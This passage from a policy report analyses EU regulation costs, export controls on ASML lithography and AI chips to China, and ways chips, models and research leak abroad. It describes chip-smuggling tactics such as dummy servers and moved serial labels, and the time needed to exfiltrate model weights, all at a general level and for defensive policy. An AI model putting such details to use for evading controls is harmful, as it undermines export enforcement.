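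Small companies that make "high-risk" applications, such as software that sorts job applicants, face a heavier burden. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance and checks would cost €9,000 to €14,500 for an average system worth €170,000, or 5 to 9 per cent of its value. A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up, at a cost of €193,000 to €330,000 according to a study for the Commission. These forecasts predate the final law, but they show why the rules hurt a start-up with one product more than a large company.

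The economists Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng compared European and American customers of a large cloud provider before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in 2018. European firms cut the data they stored by 26 per cent and their computing by 15 per cent relative to similar American firms, as if data had become 20 per cent more expensive. The study covers ordinary businesses, so its findings may not apply to developers of language models, which learn mostly from public text.

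Legal uncertainty may hinder AI developers more than the rules themselves. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator intervened, and the training did not start until May 2025.

Copyright costs are the hardest to estimate. EU law lets developers copy works for data analysis unless the owner has opted out, so developers must find and respect the opt-outs or pay for licences. A small developer can afford fewer licences than Google. But the AI Act requires foreign developers to follow these opt-outs if they sell their models in Europe, which reduces European developers' disadvantage.

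In November 2025, the Commission proposed to ease some of this with the digital omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. It wanted to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most uses, and to confirm that developers can rely on "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds, to train models on personal data. It did not propose changes to copyright law. By September 2026, three of the Commission's 12 omnibus packages on all subjects were law and three more were partly agreed. The digital package mainly gives application makers more time. It does little for a company like Mistral, whose main duties under the AI Act have applied since August 2025.

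### Is it the rules or the money?

The Tony Blair Institute considers EU digital rules costly and wants them simplified, but it points out that Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook are all older than many of the rules that people blame for Europe's weakness. The Commission was already warning in 1993 that Europe was falling behind in information technology. The period in which 30 per cent of unicorns left was mostly before the GDPR applied and entirely before the AI Act.

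Strict rules and scarce investment are hard to separate as explanations because strict rules can themselves put investors off. But European satellite and quantum companies, which the AI Act barely affects, also have trouble raising money, which is part of the reason the Scaleup Europe Fund exists. This suggests that AI rules are not the main obstacle.

Britain has no AI Act and its pension assets equal 100 per cent of GDP, yet it has no independent developer at the frontier, because Google bought DeepMind in 2014. This suggests that repealing the AI Act wouldn't be enough. Britain is weaker evidence on the effects of data protection and copyright rules, because it kept most of the GDPR and its copyright exception for data analysis is narrower than the EU's.

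Capital and compute probably explain most of the gap in frontier models, while rules matter more for small companies that build applications. Mistral's plan for up to 1 gigawatt of computing power by 2030 could test this. If its models catch up under the same laws once it has the chips, money was the main obstacle. If they still fall behind because Mistral can't use the data its rivals use, the case for changing the rules becomes much stronger.

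## Can export controls slow China?

Export controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking much more than they have slowed Chinese AI. China cannot buy the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, reportedly made only about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. But Chinese developers have also used American chips that they imported legally, rented abroad or smuggled in, and their best models are only months behind. Europe contributes through its control over the machines, but the US Congress may soon decide how strict that control will be, against the wishes of the Dutch government and the European Commission.

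### From lithography machine to model

AI chip production starts with a lithography machine, which projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The factory etches the pattern into the wafer and repeats the process for dozens of layers. It then cuts the wafer into chips. Other companies package the chips with fast memory and build them into servers for the data centres where developers train models.

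A few companies dominate each stage of AI chip production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, and South Korean firms lead in fast memory. Negele and colleagues say that every advanced AI chip depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, with the partial exception of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

Export controls on chipmaking machines work slowly but are hard to evade. A chipmaker can keep using the machines it already owns, so a sales ban may take years to reduce its output. But an EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to install it, so it is much harder to smuggle than AI chips, which fit in a suitcase. ASML sold only 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), so it can keep track of each one. Even so, Gore-Langton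 (2026) reports in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that the US commerce secretary told the company in a series of meetings that an EUV machine could be operating in China.

The physics of EUV light makes the machines difficult to copy. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and both air and glass absorb it. The machine therefore works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss. To produce the light, a laser from Trumpf, another German company, hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. The laser alone has 457,329 parts. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build their own EUV machines and failed. A Chinese competitor would have to replace Zeiss and Trumpf as well as ASML, and then make everything run reliably day and night in a factory.

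### Advanced chips without EUV

DUV machines, the older kind, use light with a longer wavelength, 193 nanometres in the best models. The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the production process. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They have an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.3, they print lines about 43 nanometres wide, while a standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, prints lines about 12 nanometres wide.

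Chips marketed as "7-nanometre" have lines about 20 nanometres wide. A DUV machine can still make these chips by multi-patterning. The factory splits the pattern into several exposures with widely spaced lines, and prints each exposure's lines in the gaps left by the others. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces 7-nanometre chips this way and may be able to make 5-nanometre ones.

Multi-patterning takes longer and ruins more chips. Suppose a chip has 20 fine layers and each exposure, with its etching, spoils 1 per cent of the chips. With one EUV exposure per layer, 82 per cent of the chips survive (0.99 to the power 20). With three DUV exposures per layer, only 55 per cent do (0.99 to the power 60). The factory also needs three times as many exposures per chip, so the same number of exposures produces only 22 per cent as many good chips. DUV machines complete each exposure faster,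 which makes up for some of the loss.

The problem is worst for AI chips because they are very large, and one defect can ruin a whole chip. If 80 per cent of small phone chips work and defects fall at random, only about 26 per cent of chips six times as large will work (0.8 to the power 6). Designers can save some defective chips by switching off the damaged parts. Even so, a good Chinese phone processor is weak evidence that China can mass-produce AI chips.

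### European and American law

The EU's dual-use regulation uses the same formula to decide which machines need a licence. It sets k at 0.35 and covers machines that can print lines of 45 nanometres or less. EUV machines are far below this limit. The formula gives 50 nanometres for an immersion DUV machine, so the common European list did not cover it.

The Netherlands closed the gap on its own under Article 9 of the regulation, which lets a government control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Since September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its most advanced DUV machines. Article 10 lets other member states apply the Dutch list to exports from their own territory but doesn't require them to.

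Most of the EU's common export control list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on controls by consensus. Russia is a member and can block new entries. In 2025 the Commission got around this by adding some chipmaking equipment and advanced chips that member states had agreed outside the group to control.

American law reaches much further. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of equipment derived from it. This covers most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. ASML is especially exposed because it relies on its American laser division, Cymer, and employs many people in the US. Washington has used the rule to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls, by exempting those that do. The Dutch government therefore grants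 the licences, but if it is less strict than Washington wants, the US can apply its own controls.

### Restrictions since 2019

Export restrictions on chipmaking machines began with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 2019 and may soon extend to the servicing of older equipment. The Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry* explains how the US pressed the Netherlands and Japan to go further in 2023. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* traces the American chip rules to 2022.

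| Date | Who | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | No EUV machines for China |
| October 2022 | US | Ban on top AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and on advanced chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the most advanced DUV machines |
| October 2023 | US | Chip ban extended to related designs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for two older immersion DUV models |
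| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment |
| April–July 2025 | US | Sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip stopped, then allowed again |
| November 2025 | EU | Some chipmaking equipment and advanced chips added to the common list |
| January 2026 | US | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's stronger H200 chip |
| November 2026 | US | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |
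| December 2026 | US | MATCH Act before Congress |

The November 2026 rule deals with rented computing power. Until then, a Chinese company could legally use an American chip in Malaysia that it couldn't import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

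The MATCH Act matters most to Europe. A Republican and a Democratic senator introduced it in April 2026. According to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies have comparable controls on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If an ally fell short, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's companies. A company that disobeyed would lose access to American components and intellectual property. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, expects the bill to cover sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines.

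The bill's supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The House's version included it by 8 December (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*). As of 9 December, Congress had not yet voted, and President Trump could still veto the package.

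The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the restrictions in the US bill go "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them on each other. If the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it.

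### How much have controls held China back?

The best evidence that the controls work is how few AI chips China makes. Huawei made 200,000 in 2025, while Chinese companies imported roughly one million American chips in 2024, according to Negele and colleagues. SMIC still uses DUV machines to make chips of a generation that TSMC began mass-producing in 2018. With EUV machines, SMIC could make smaller, more efficient chips and waste fewer of them.

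The method used earlier to convert compute into months gives a rough estimate of how far export controls could set China back. If China lost one million imported chips a year and kept only 200,000 domestic ones of similar quality, its annual supply of new chips would shrink to a sixth. If its total compute eventually shrank by the same factor, Chinese developers would fall another 8 to 13 months behind. This is close to an upper limit, because China keeps the chips it already has, rents others abroad and is increasing its own production. Controls that only halved its compute would add 3 to 5 months to the gap.

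Chinese developers themselves say they lack compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report, published in December 2025, attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to its having used less training compute than the leading closed models. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research. Companies that want to buy more chips have a reason to complain, but Beijing wants them to use domestic chips, so their admissions still deserve some weight.

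Chinese companies also prepared for the controls by buying machines early. According to ASML's annual reports, China's share of its sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2024. Part of the increase came from older orders that ASML filled when other customers postponed theirs. The machines can run for decades, which is one reason American legislators are now interested in servicing.

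The success of Chinese models shows that the controls have not kept China far behind, but China may still depend on American chips. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in foreign data centres. The article doesn't describe these signs, so its claim is weak evidence on its own. A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies gives it some support. Jefferies expects the new American rules to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Some of the lost sales would be to customers with no link to China. But Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest reported quarter, so Chinese companies may well have obtained more American compute by renting it than by importing it.

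### Do controls create their own competitor?

Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy Chinese machines, because foreign ones were better and a chip factory loses a lot of money when an unproven machine breaks down. Chinese toolmakers therefore had few demanding customers to learn from, but the controls have given them some. SMIC is testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a start-up in Shanghai, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment also makes less advanced ones.

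China is also working on EUV. SiCarrier is reportedly developing a machine code-named "Mount Everest". Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Even then, producing millions of chips at a reasonable cost would be much harder than making a few.

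Demand for Chinese AI chips is also growing with the government's help. When the first Nvidia H200s reached China in August 2026, Beijing admitted them only under case-by-case import licences. James (2026) argued in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that they had come too late, because domestic chips were already taking over the market. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Chinese state media conclude that restrictions only make China stronger (for example, Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense*).

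But China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, five years before the Dutch stopped EUV exports. Negele and colleagues note that some think the Chinese chip industry couldn't go much faster than it already does. The controls have probably done more to bring customers to Chinese toolmakers than to make the state more ambitious. Lifting the controls now would not necessarily take those customers away, since Beijing is limiting imports even of chips that Washington allows.

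The two arguments largely concern different periods. If China can't produce EUV machines in quantity before the early 2030s, the controls will limit its compute until then. After that, ASML may face a strong Chinese competitor, and Europe would lose the ability to withhold anything. A government should accept that trade-off if it expects AGI before 2030, but one that expects AGI in 2040 has more reason to worry about the controls' long-term effect on ASML.

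Beijing's limits on imported chips strengthen the case for controlling exports of chipmaking machines. If China turns down foreign chips, it has to make its own, and for now it makes its better ones with DUV machines that ASML built and services.

### Washington's changes of course

The US has repeatedly changed its policy on selling chips to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It allowed sales again in July and then announced a 15 per cent fee on them. It then moved to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the US. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that ten Chinese companies received American approval to buy the H200.

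The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 with more memory, so the Hong Kong stock had about as much computing power as the EU requires of all seven gigafactories combined.

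That figure may be too high. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would be only $4,000 per chip if it had sold 600,000, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or many of the chips were still unsold. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipments to China but did not explain why. Another bill attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

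These changes make controls harder to defend in Europe. The Netherlands withholds ASML's machines to keep China from making advanced chips. If an American company then sells China the finished chips, ASML has given up revenue for a much smaller security benefit. The costs are also unequal, since Nvidia, at its October-quarter rate, would have earned $9.6 billion (€8.3 billion) a year from licensed sales to China, while the MATCH Act could cost ASML €5–7 billion a year. A Dutch minister who asks parliament to accept that loss can't promise that Washington will keep the same policy for a year.

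Selling China chips while withholding chipmaking machines can make sense as a way to keep it dependent. Chinese developers would go on using Nvidia's software, and Chinese chipmakers would have fewer customers. In April 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called giving up the Chinese market a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News. But the sales add to China's compute immediately, while the benefit depends on China choosing to stay dependent, and Beijing's import limits suggest that it won't.

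### What controls cost Europe

The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the MATCH Act could threaten €5–7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15 to 21 per cent of the company's total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025. It also thought demand was strong enough for ASML to sell most of the affected machines elsewhere, which would make the short-term loss much smaller. But that demand depends on the AI building boom, and losing Chinese customers would cost ASML more if the boom ended. Zeiss, which supplies ASML, says the bill would put a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies.

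Retaliation could cost more because it would also hit other industries. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its main target was the US, which had just raised tariffs, but some European car suppliers had to stop production lines within two months. In October 2025 China announced far broader rules. They would have covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad. China suspended these rules for a year after Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan that month, but kept the April licence requirement. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's response when American legislators moved to attach the chip bills to the defence package in July 2026.

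The dispute over Nexperia showed that China can also apply pressure by withholding simple chips. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company, makes basic chips for cars. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block the company's decisions because it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers warned of shutdowns within weeks, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Any Dutch minister considering tighter limits on ASML will remember how quickly the dispute put car production at risk, even though it was not about lithography.

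The EU wants to reduce this weakness with a European Corporation on Critical Raw Materials, which would help Europe buy and stockpile materials for chips, batteries and defence. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) said that Europe depends on China for more than 80 per cent of many critical raw materials and 90 per cent of some rare earths. A stockpile would give factories a few months to find other suppliers, but replacing Chinese refineries would take years. If the EU plans to tighten export controls, it should build the stockpile first, because China could respond within days.

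The risk of losing sales to Europe could also discourage China from a complete cut-off. Europe's trade deficit with China is €1 billion a day, and von der Leyen argues that China needs the European market because demand at home is weak. But China can hurt particular industries without a complete cut-off.

### What could Europe tighten?

Europe could tighten controls in several ways, which differ mainly in how quickly they would affect China and how much they would cost.

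| Option | What it would add | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-wide control list | The same controls on chipmaking equipment in every member state | Member states first, then the Commission | Licences stay national |
| Limits on servicing | Lower output from machines already in China | Chiefly the Netherlands | Could also hit ordinary chips |
| Component controls | Fewer foreign parts for Chinese toolmakers | Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and the US | Many parts have ordinary uses |
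| Common allied regime | No supplier can replace another's sales | All main suppliers, including the US | Changing American policy |

The main advantage of moving the Dutch DUV controls to the EU list would be political, because China could less easily single out one country for a decision made by the whole EU. French President Emmanuel Macron has already said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. An EU-wide list would also stop other European companies from selling equipment that the Netherlands controls, but it would not stop many more machines from reaching China, since ASML is in the Netherlands and already subject to Dutch controls. The Commission would still need a way to compare licensing decisions, because a common list achieves little if one authority approves what another refuses.

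Limits on servicing would work fastest. Lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment, and without them more chips would fail and the machines would stop more often. But the same DUV machines make chips for cars and household appliances, so a complete ban on servicing could disrupt supplies that European industry needs. ASML's engineers would also no longer see how its machines in China are used, and Chinese technicians would learn to repair them. A ban limited to factories that make advanced chips would avoid much of this damage, although a chipmaker could move parts from one factory to another.

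Controls on components would slow China's efforts to replace foreign chipmaking tools with its own. A Chinese toolmaker that can't yet make a good enough mirror, laser or precision stage has to buy one abroad, and few companies sell them. Europe would lose little revenue at first, because Chinese toolmakers still buy far less than ASML does. These parts are hard to tell apart from ordinary industrial goods, since a company that buys a powerful laser may want it for cutting steel. Germany would have to do much of the licensing, and Japan would have to join, since Japanese companies make many of the same parts.

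A common allied regime would work best if it lasted. If only the Netherlands restricted immersion DUV machines, Japan's Nikon could offer its own, so both countries need the same rules. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI, already provides a loose framework. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the Netherlands joined in June 2026 while lobbying against the MATCH Act. The Centre for European Reform thinks that Europe should reject the MATCH Act's unilateral approach and seek a deal with Washington, because European governments are now more united and tougher on China. ECFR's *Back to the future* suggests that Europe offer to keep restricting lithography exports in return for a secure supply of AI chips.

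Any such deal would have to limit American chip sales as well as European machine sales. Even if the allies agreed on controls for every lithography machine and spare part, the US government could undo much of the effect by approving another shipment of finished chips.

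## How could chips, models and research be kept from leaking to China?

The EU can protect European companies, laboratories and trade secrets, but it has little control over the routes that probably matter most. Smuggled chips and rented computing power mostly reach Chinese developers through Asia, and distillation takes place on American companies' servers. Europe's protections are also incomplete. A stricter law on foreign takeovers will not apply until January 2028, and the EU's texts on research partnerships and on European investment in Chinese AI are not binding.

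### Chips that vanish after delivery

Chip smugglers need a legitimate-looking buyer outside China to order servers, claim it will use them itself and then send them on. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer this way in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within about three weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors say the group set up thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors, and cameras filmed two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

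On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese defendant who allegedly financed the purchases. The new indictment links the scheme to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and to customers with ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). One of the defendant's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

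If a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, $510 million buys about 13,000 chips, three times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is small compared with the roughly one million American chips that China imported that year, but it equals 70 per cent of the 200,000 chips that Huawei made in 2025. If Chinese developers had no other source of chips, stopping all smuggling would set them back by two to four months, using the earlier method of converting compute into months. They do have other sources, so the real effect would be smaller.

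Exporters in the EU also need a licence for advanced chips, but a licence check only shows who is buying a server and can't show where it will be a year later. Nvidia's chief executive told the US Senate that diversion probably happens at his "customer's customer's customer". Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same route in four American cases since 2025 and notes that the responsible agency has little money. The EU divides the same work among 27 national authorities.

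Location checks could help. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills in the US defence package, would require them for advanced chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a response but can't make it arrive sooner. If he disconnects the chip, inspectors learn only that it has stopped responding, but they still know which warehouse to visit.

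European buyers have reason to worry that an American system for tracking chips in their data centres could later be used to shut those chips down. Checking a chip's location doesn't require the ability to shut it down. The EU could run the servers that measure location on its own territory and tell the US government only whether a chip is still where it should be.

### Renting instead of buying

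Chinese developers also rent American chips in other countries. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 chips for three months would cost about $55 million, compared with $400 million to buy them in servers.

The EU's dual-use regulation applies when something leaves the EU, so it doesn't clearly apply when a customer in Beijing remotely rents a chip in Frankfurt. The American rule of November 2026 does cover European data centres with American chips. Europe therefore relies on Washington to keep European data centres from training Chinese models, and Washington could relax the rule without consulting Europe. The planned gigafactories will have to screen their users, but EU law puts no comparable duty on ordinary commercial data centres.

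A country that rents compute to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips keeps some control, because the operator can end the contract at any time, while chips can't be recalled once they are in China. But the customer can download a finished model and keep it, so ending the contract only prevents further training.

The obvious gap is that cloud providers don't have to identify customers who rent very large numbers of chips, or those customers' parent companies. Requiring this would mean more paperwork for providers, and they might lose some customers to other countries. The burden would be modest if the requirement began at a few thousand chips, because hardly any European company rents that many.

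### Takeovers and new laboratories

A takeover can transfer a team, its patents and its unpublished know-how all at once. In 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought the German robot manufacturer Kuka for about €4.5 billion. Governments have since become more cautious, and in 2022 Germany blocked the sale of a chip factory in Dortmund to a Swedish company with a Chinese owner.

According to Yicai's *欧盟外资审查新规生效* ("New EU rules on screening foreign investment take effect", 2026), all 27 member states have had a screening system since Cyprus introduced one in April. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) sets a common minimum for these systems. From 17 January 2028, foreign investors will need approval before taking control of, or gaining real influence over, a company that works on semiconductors, quantum technology, listed dual-use goods or certain kinds of AI. National authorities have 45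 days for a first review and can then open a longer investigation. The rules also cover foreign investors acting through an EU subsidiary, as in the Dortmund case.

The AI part covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", systems based on them, and weaker general-purpose models suitable for space or defence. The AI Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If each of Mistral's 4,000 chips did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, training Large 4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in two months. That would put Europe's best-known developer only just above the threshold, and a start-up with a valuable new training method but only small models could fall below it.

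New facilities are a bigger gap. A Chinese company can open a laboratory in Munich and hire a start-up's researchers without buying the start-up, and the common minimum exempts such investments. Member states may still cover them, and Yicai reports that Germany and the Netherlands are tightening their rules for data centres. National governments also make the final decision on any deal. They must consider any opinion the Commission issues but need not follow it. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* therefore expects national differences to remain.

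Critics can object that screening could make it even harder for European start-ups to raise money. The regulation forbids discrimination between non-EU countries, so an American company that wants to buy a European chip designer faces the same procedure as a Chinese one. Supporters can reply that the law exempts purely financial stakes, which include many fund investments, and that 45 days is short compared with the time most takeovers take.

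### European money in Chinese AI

An investor in a Chinese AI company brings money and often advice and contacts. In January 2025 the Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EC Recommendation calls on Member States to review outbound investments* (2025). The review covers investments since January 2021, and the final national reports were due on 30 June 2026. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* found no details of a possible EU screening system.

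The United States already restricts outbound technology investments by law. Its rules apply to certain Chinese companies, while the EU's recommendation on monitoring them treats all countries alike, according to Sidley's *EU addresses technology leakage through outbound investment monitoring* (2025). The Commission's economic security package of 9 December would allow restrictions on exports and financing, according to ABC News' *EU rolls out economic defenses aimed at China in all but name* (2026). But the Commission designed it mainly to respond to economic pressure and protect supplies, so it would not replace regular screening.

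European money probably makes little difference to China, since China has plenty of capital and European funds struggle to finance large start-ups even at home. Binding rules would mainly keep experienced European investors from replacing American ones. Noerr's *Strengthening the EU's economic security* notes that the American programme gives the EU strong incentives to follow. A narrow ban on investing in advanced chips and frontier AI in China would cost Europe little, unless the national reports show much larger sums than expected.

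### Research partnerships

Knowledge also leaves through joint projects, visiting researchers and laboratories that foreign companies sponsor. Most of it is meant for publication, so the risk lies in what doesn't appear in papers, such as failed experiments, unpublished code and practical experience with expensive equipment.

In 2022 the Dutch outlet Follow the Money and partner newsrooms examined about 353,000 joint studies by European and Chinese researchers, covering all sciences over two decades. They found almost 3,000, less than 1 per cent, in which the Chinese partner belonged to an institution with direct links to the army. The count leaves out civilian universities that also do military work, and it does not measure how useful the studies were to the army.

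The EU's main text on research security is a non-binding Council recommendation from May 2024. It asks governments to advise universities, and asks universities to check the topic, partner and funding source before they sign an agreement. Export control law is binding, but it exempts basic research and anything already public. Some institutions have set their own limits. Since 2023, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg has refused researchers whose only funding is a Chinese state scholarship.

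A Dutch bill published in 2025 would go further by having the government screen people before they work with sensitive knowledge, which would affect thousands of researchers and students a year. Critics object that good candidates will not wait months for a decision when an American or British university has already made them an offer. They add that Europe cannot afford to lose Chinese researchers, who by one count make up nearly half of the world's best in AI. Defenders of screening reply that the state can limit it to a few fields and to people with military ties or obligations to the Chinese state, and set a deadline of a few weeks. This works only if the authorities have enough staff to meet the deadline. Checks based on nationality alone would burden many harmless people and miss Europeans who sell secrets.

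### Thefts at ASML

ASML's best-documented loss was in California, where a jury found in 2018 that XTAL, a start-up founded by former ASML employees, had stolen software that helps chipmakers correct their patterns. A court awarded ASML $845 million the following year, but XTAL was already bankrupt. ASML later warned that a Beijing company related to XTAL might be selling products based on the stolen secrets. In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It didn't consider the loss material but said export control rules might have been broken. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced another former ASML employee, an engineer, to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia.

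All three cases involved insiders, who don't have to break into a network to reach its files. A 2016 EU directive lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets, and since May 2025 Dutch criminal law has covered more kinds of espionage for foreign governments. Neither helps much once the files and the thief are in China. The best protection is to give engineers access only to the parts of a machine they work on, and to raise an alarm when someone copies unusually many files. This slows down engineers who need to solve problems together, but the delay is worth accepting for a company with no equal in the world.

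### Protecting model weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the trained model without the cost of training it. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte. That fits on a small portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. If the data centre limited all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the transfer would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff a much better chance of noticing. The model's written answers need little bandwidth, though a provider with many customers would need a higher limit.

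*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, describes 38 ways to attack an AI developer and five levels of security. The first level stops amateurs, and the fifth should withstand the most capable states. Reaching the fifth would take years and require help from national security agencies.

EU law sets no specific security level for AI models. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide "adequate" cybersecurity. The voluntary code that Mistral and the leading American developers signed requires protection against insiders and non-state attackers, but largely lets each company decide whether to prepare for attacks by a hostile state. The EU's common export control list of November 2025 has no entry for AI model weights.

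The EU could set security requirements that rise with a model's abilities. A fixed standard would cost money and slow research, because staff would have to work on isolated networks. Demanding the highest level of security from Mistral today would be wasteful, since anyone can download its newest model. But the EU could start preparing the gigafactories now, because strong physical security is hard to add to a finished building.

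### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which doesn't require breaking into a server. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

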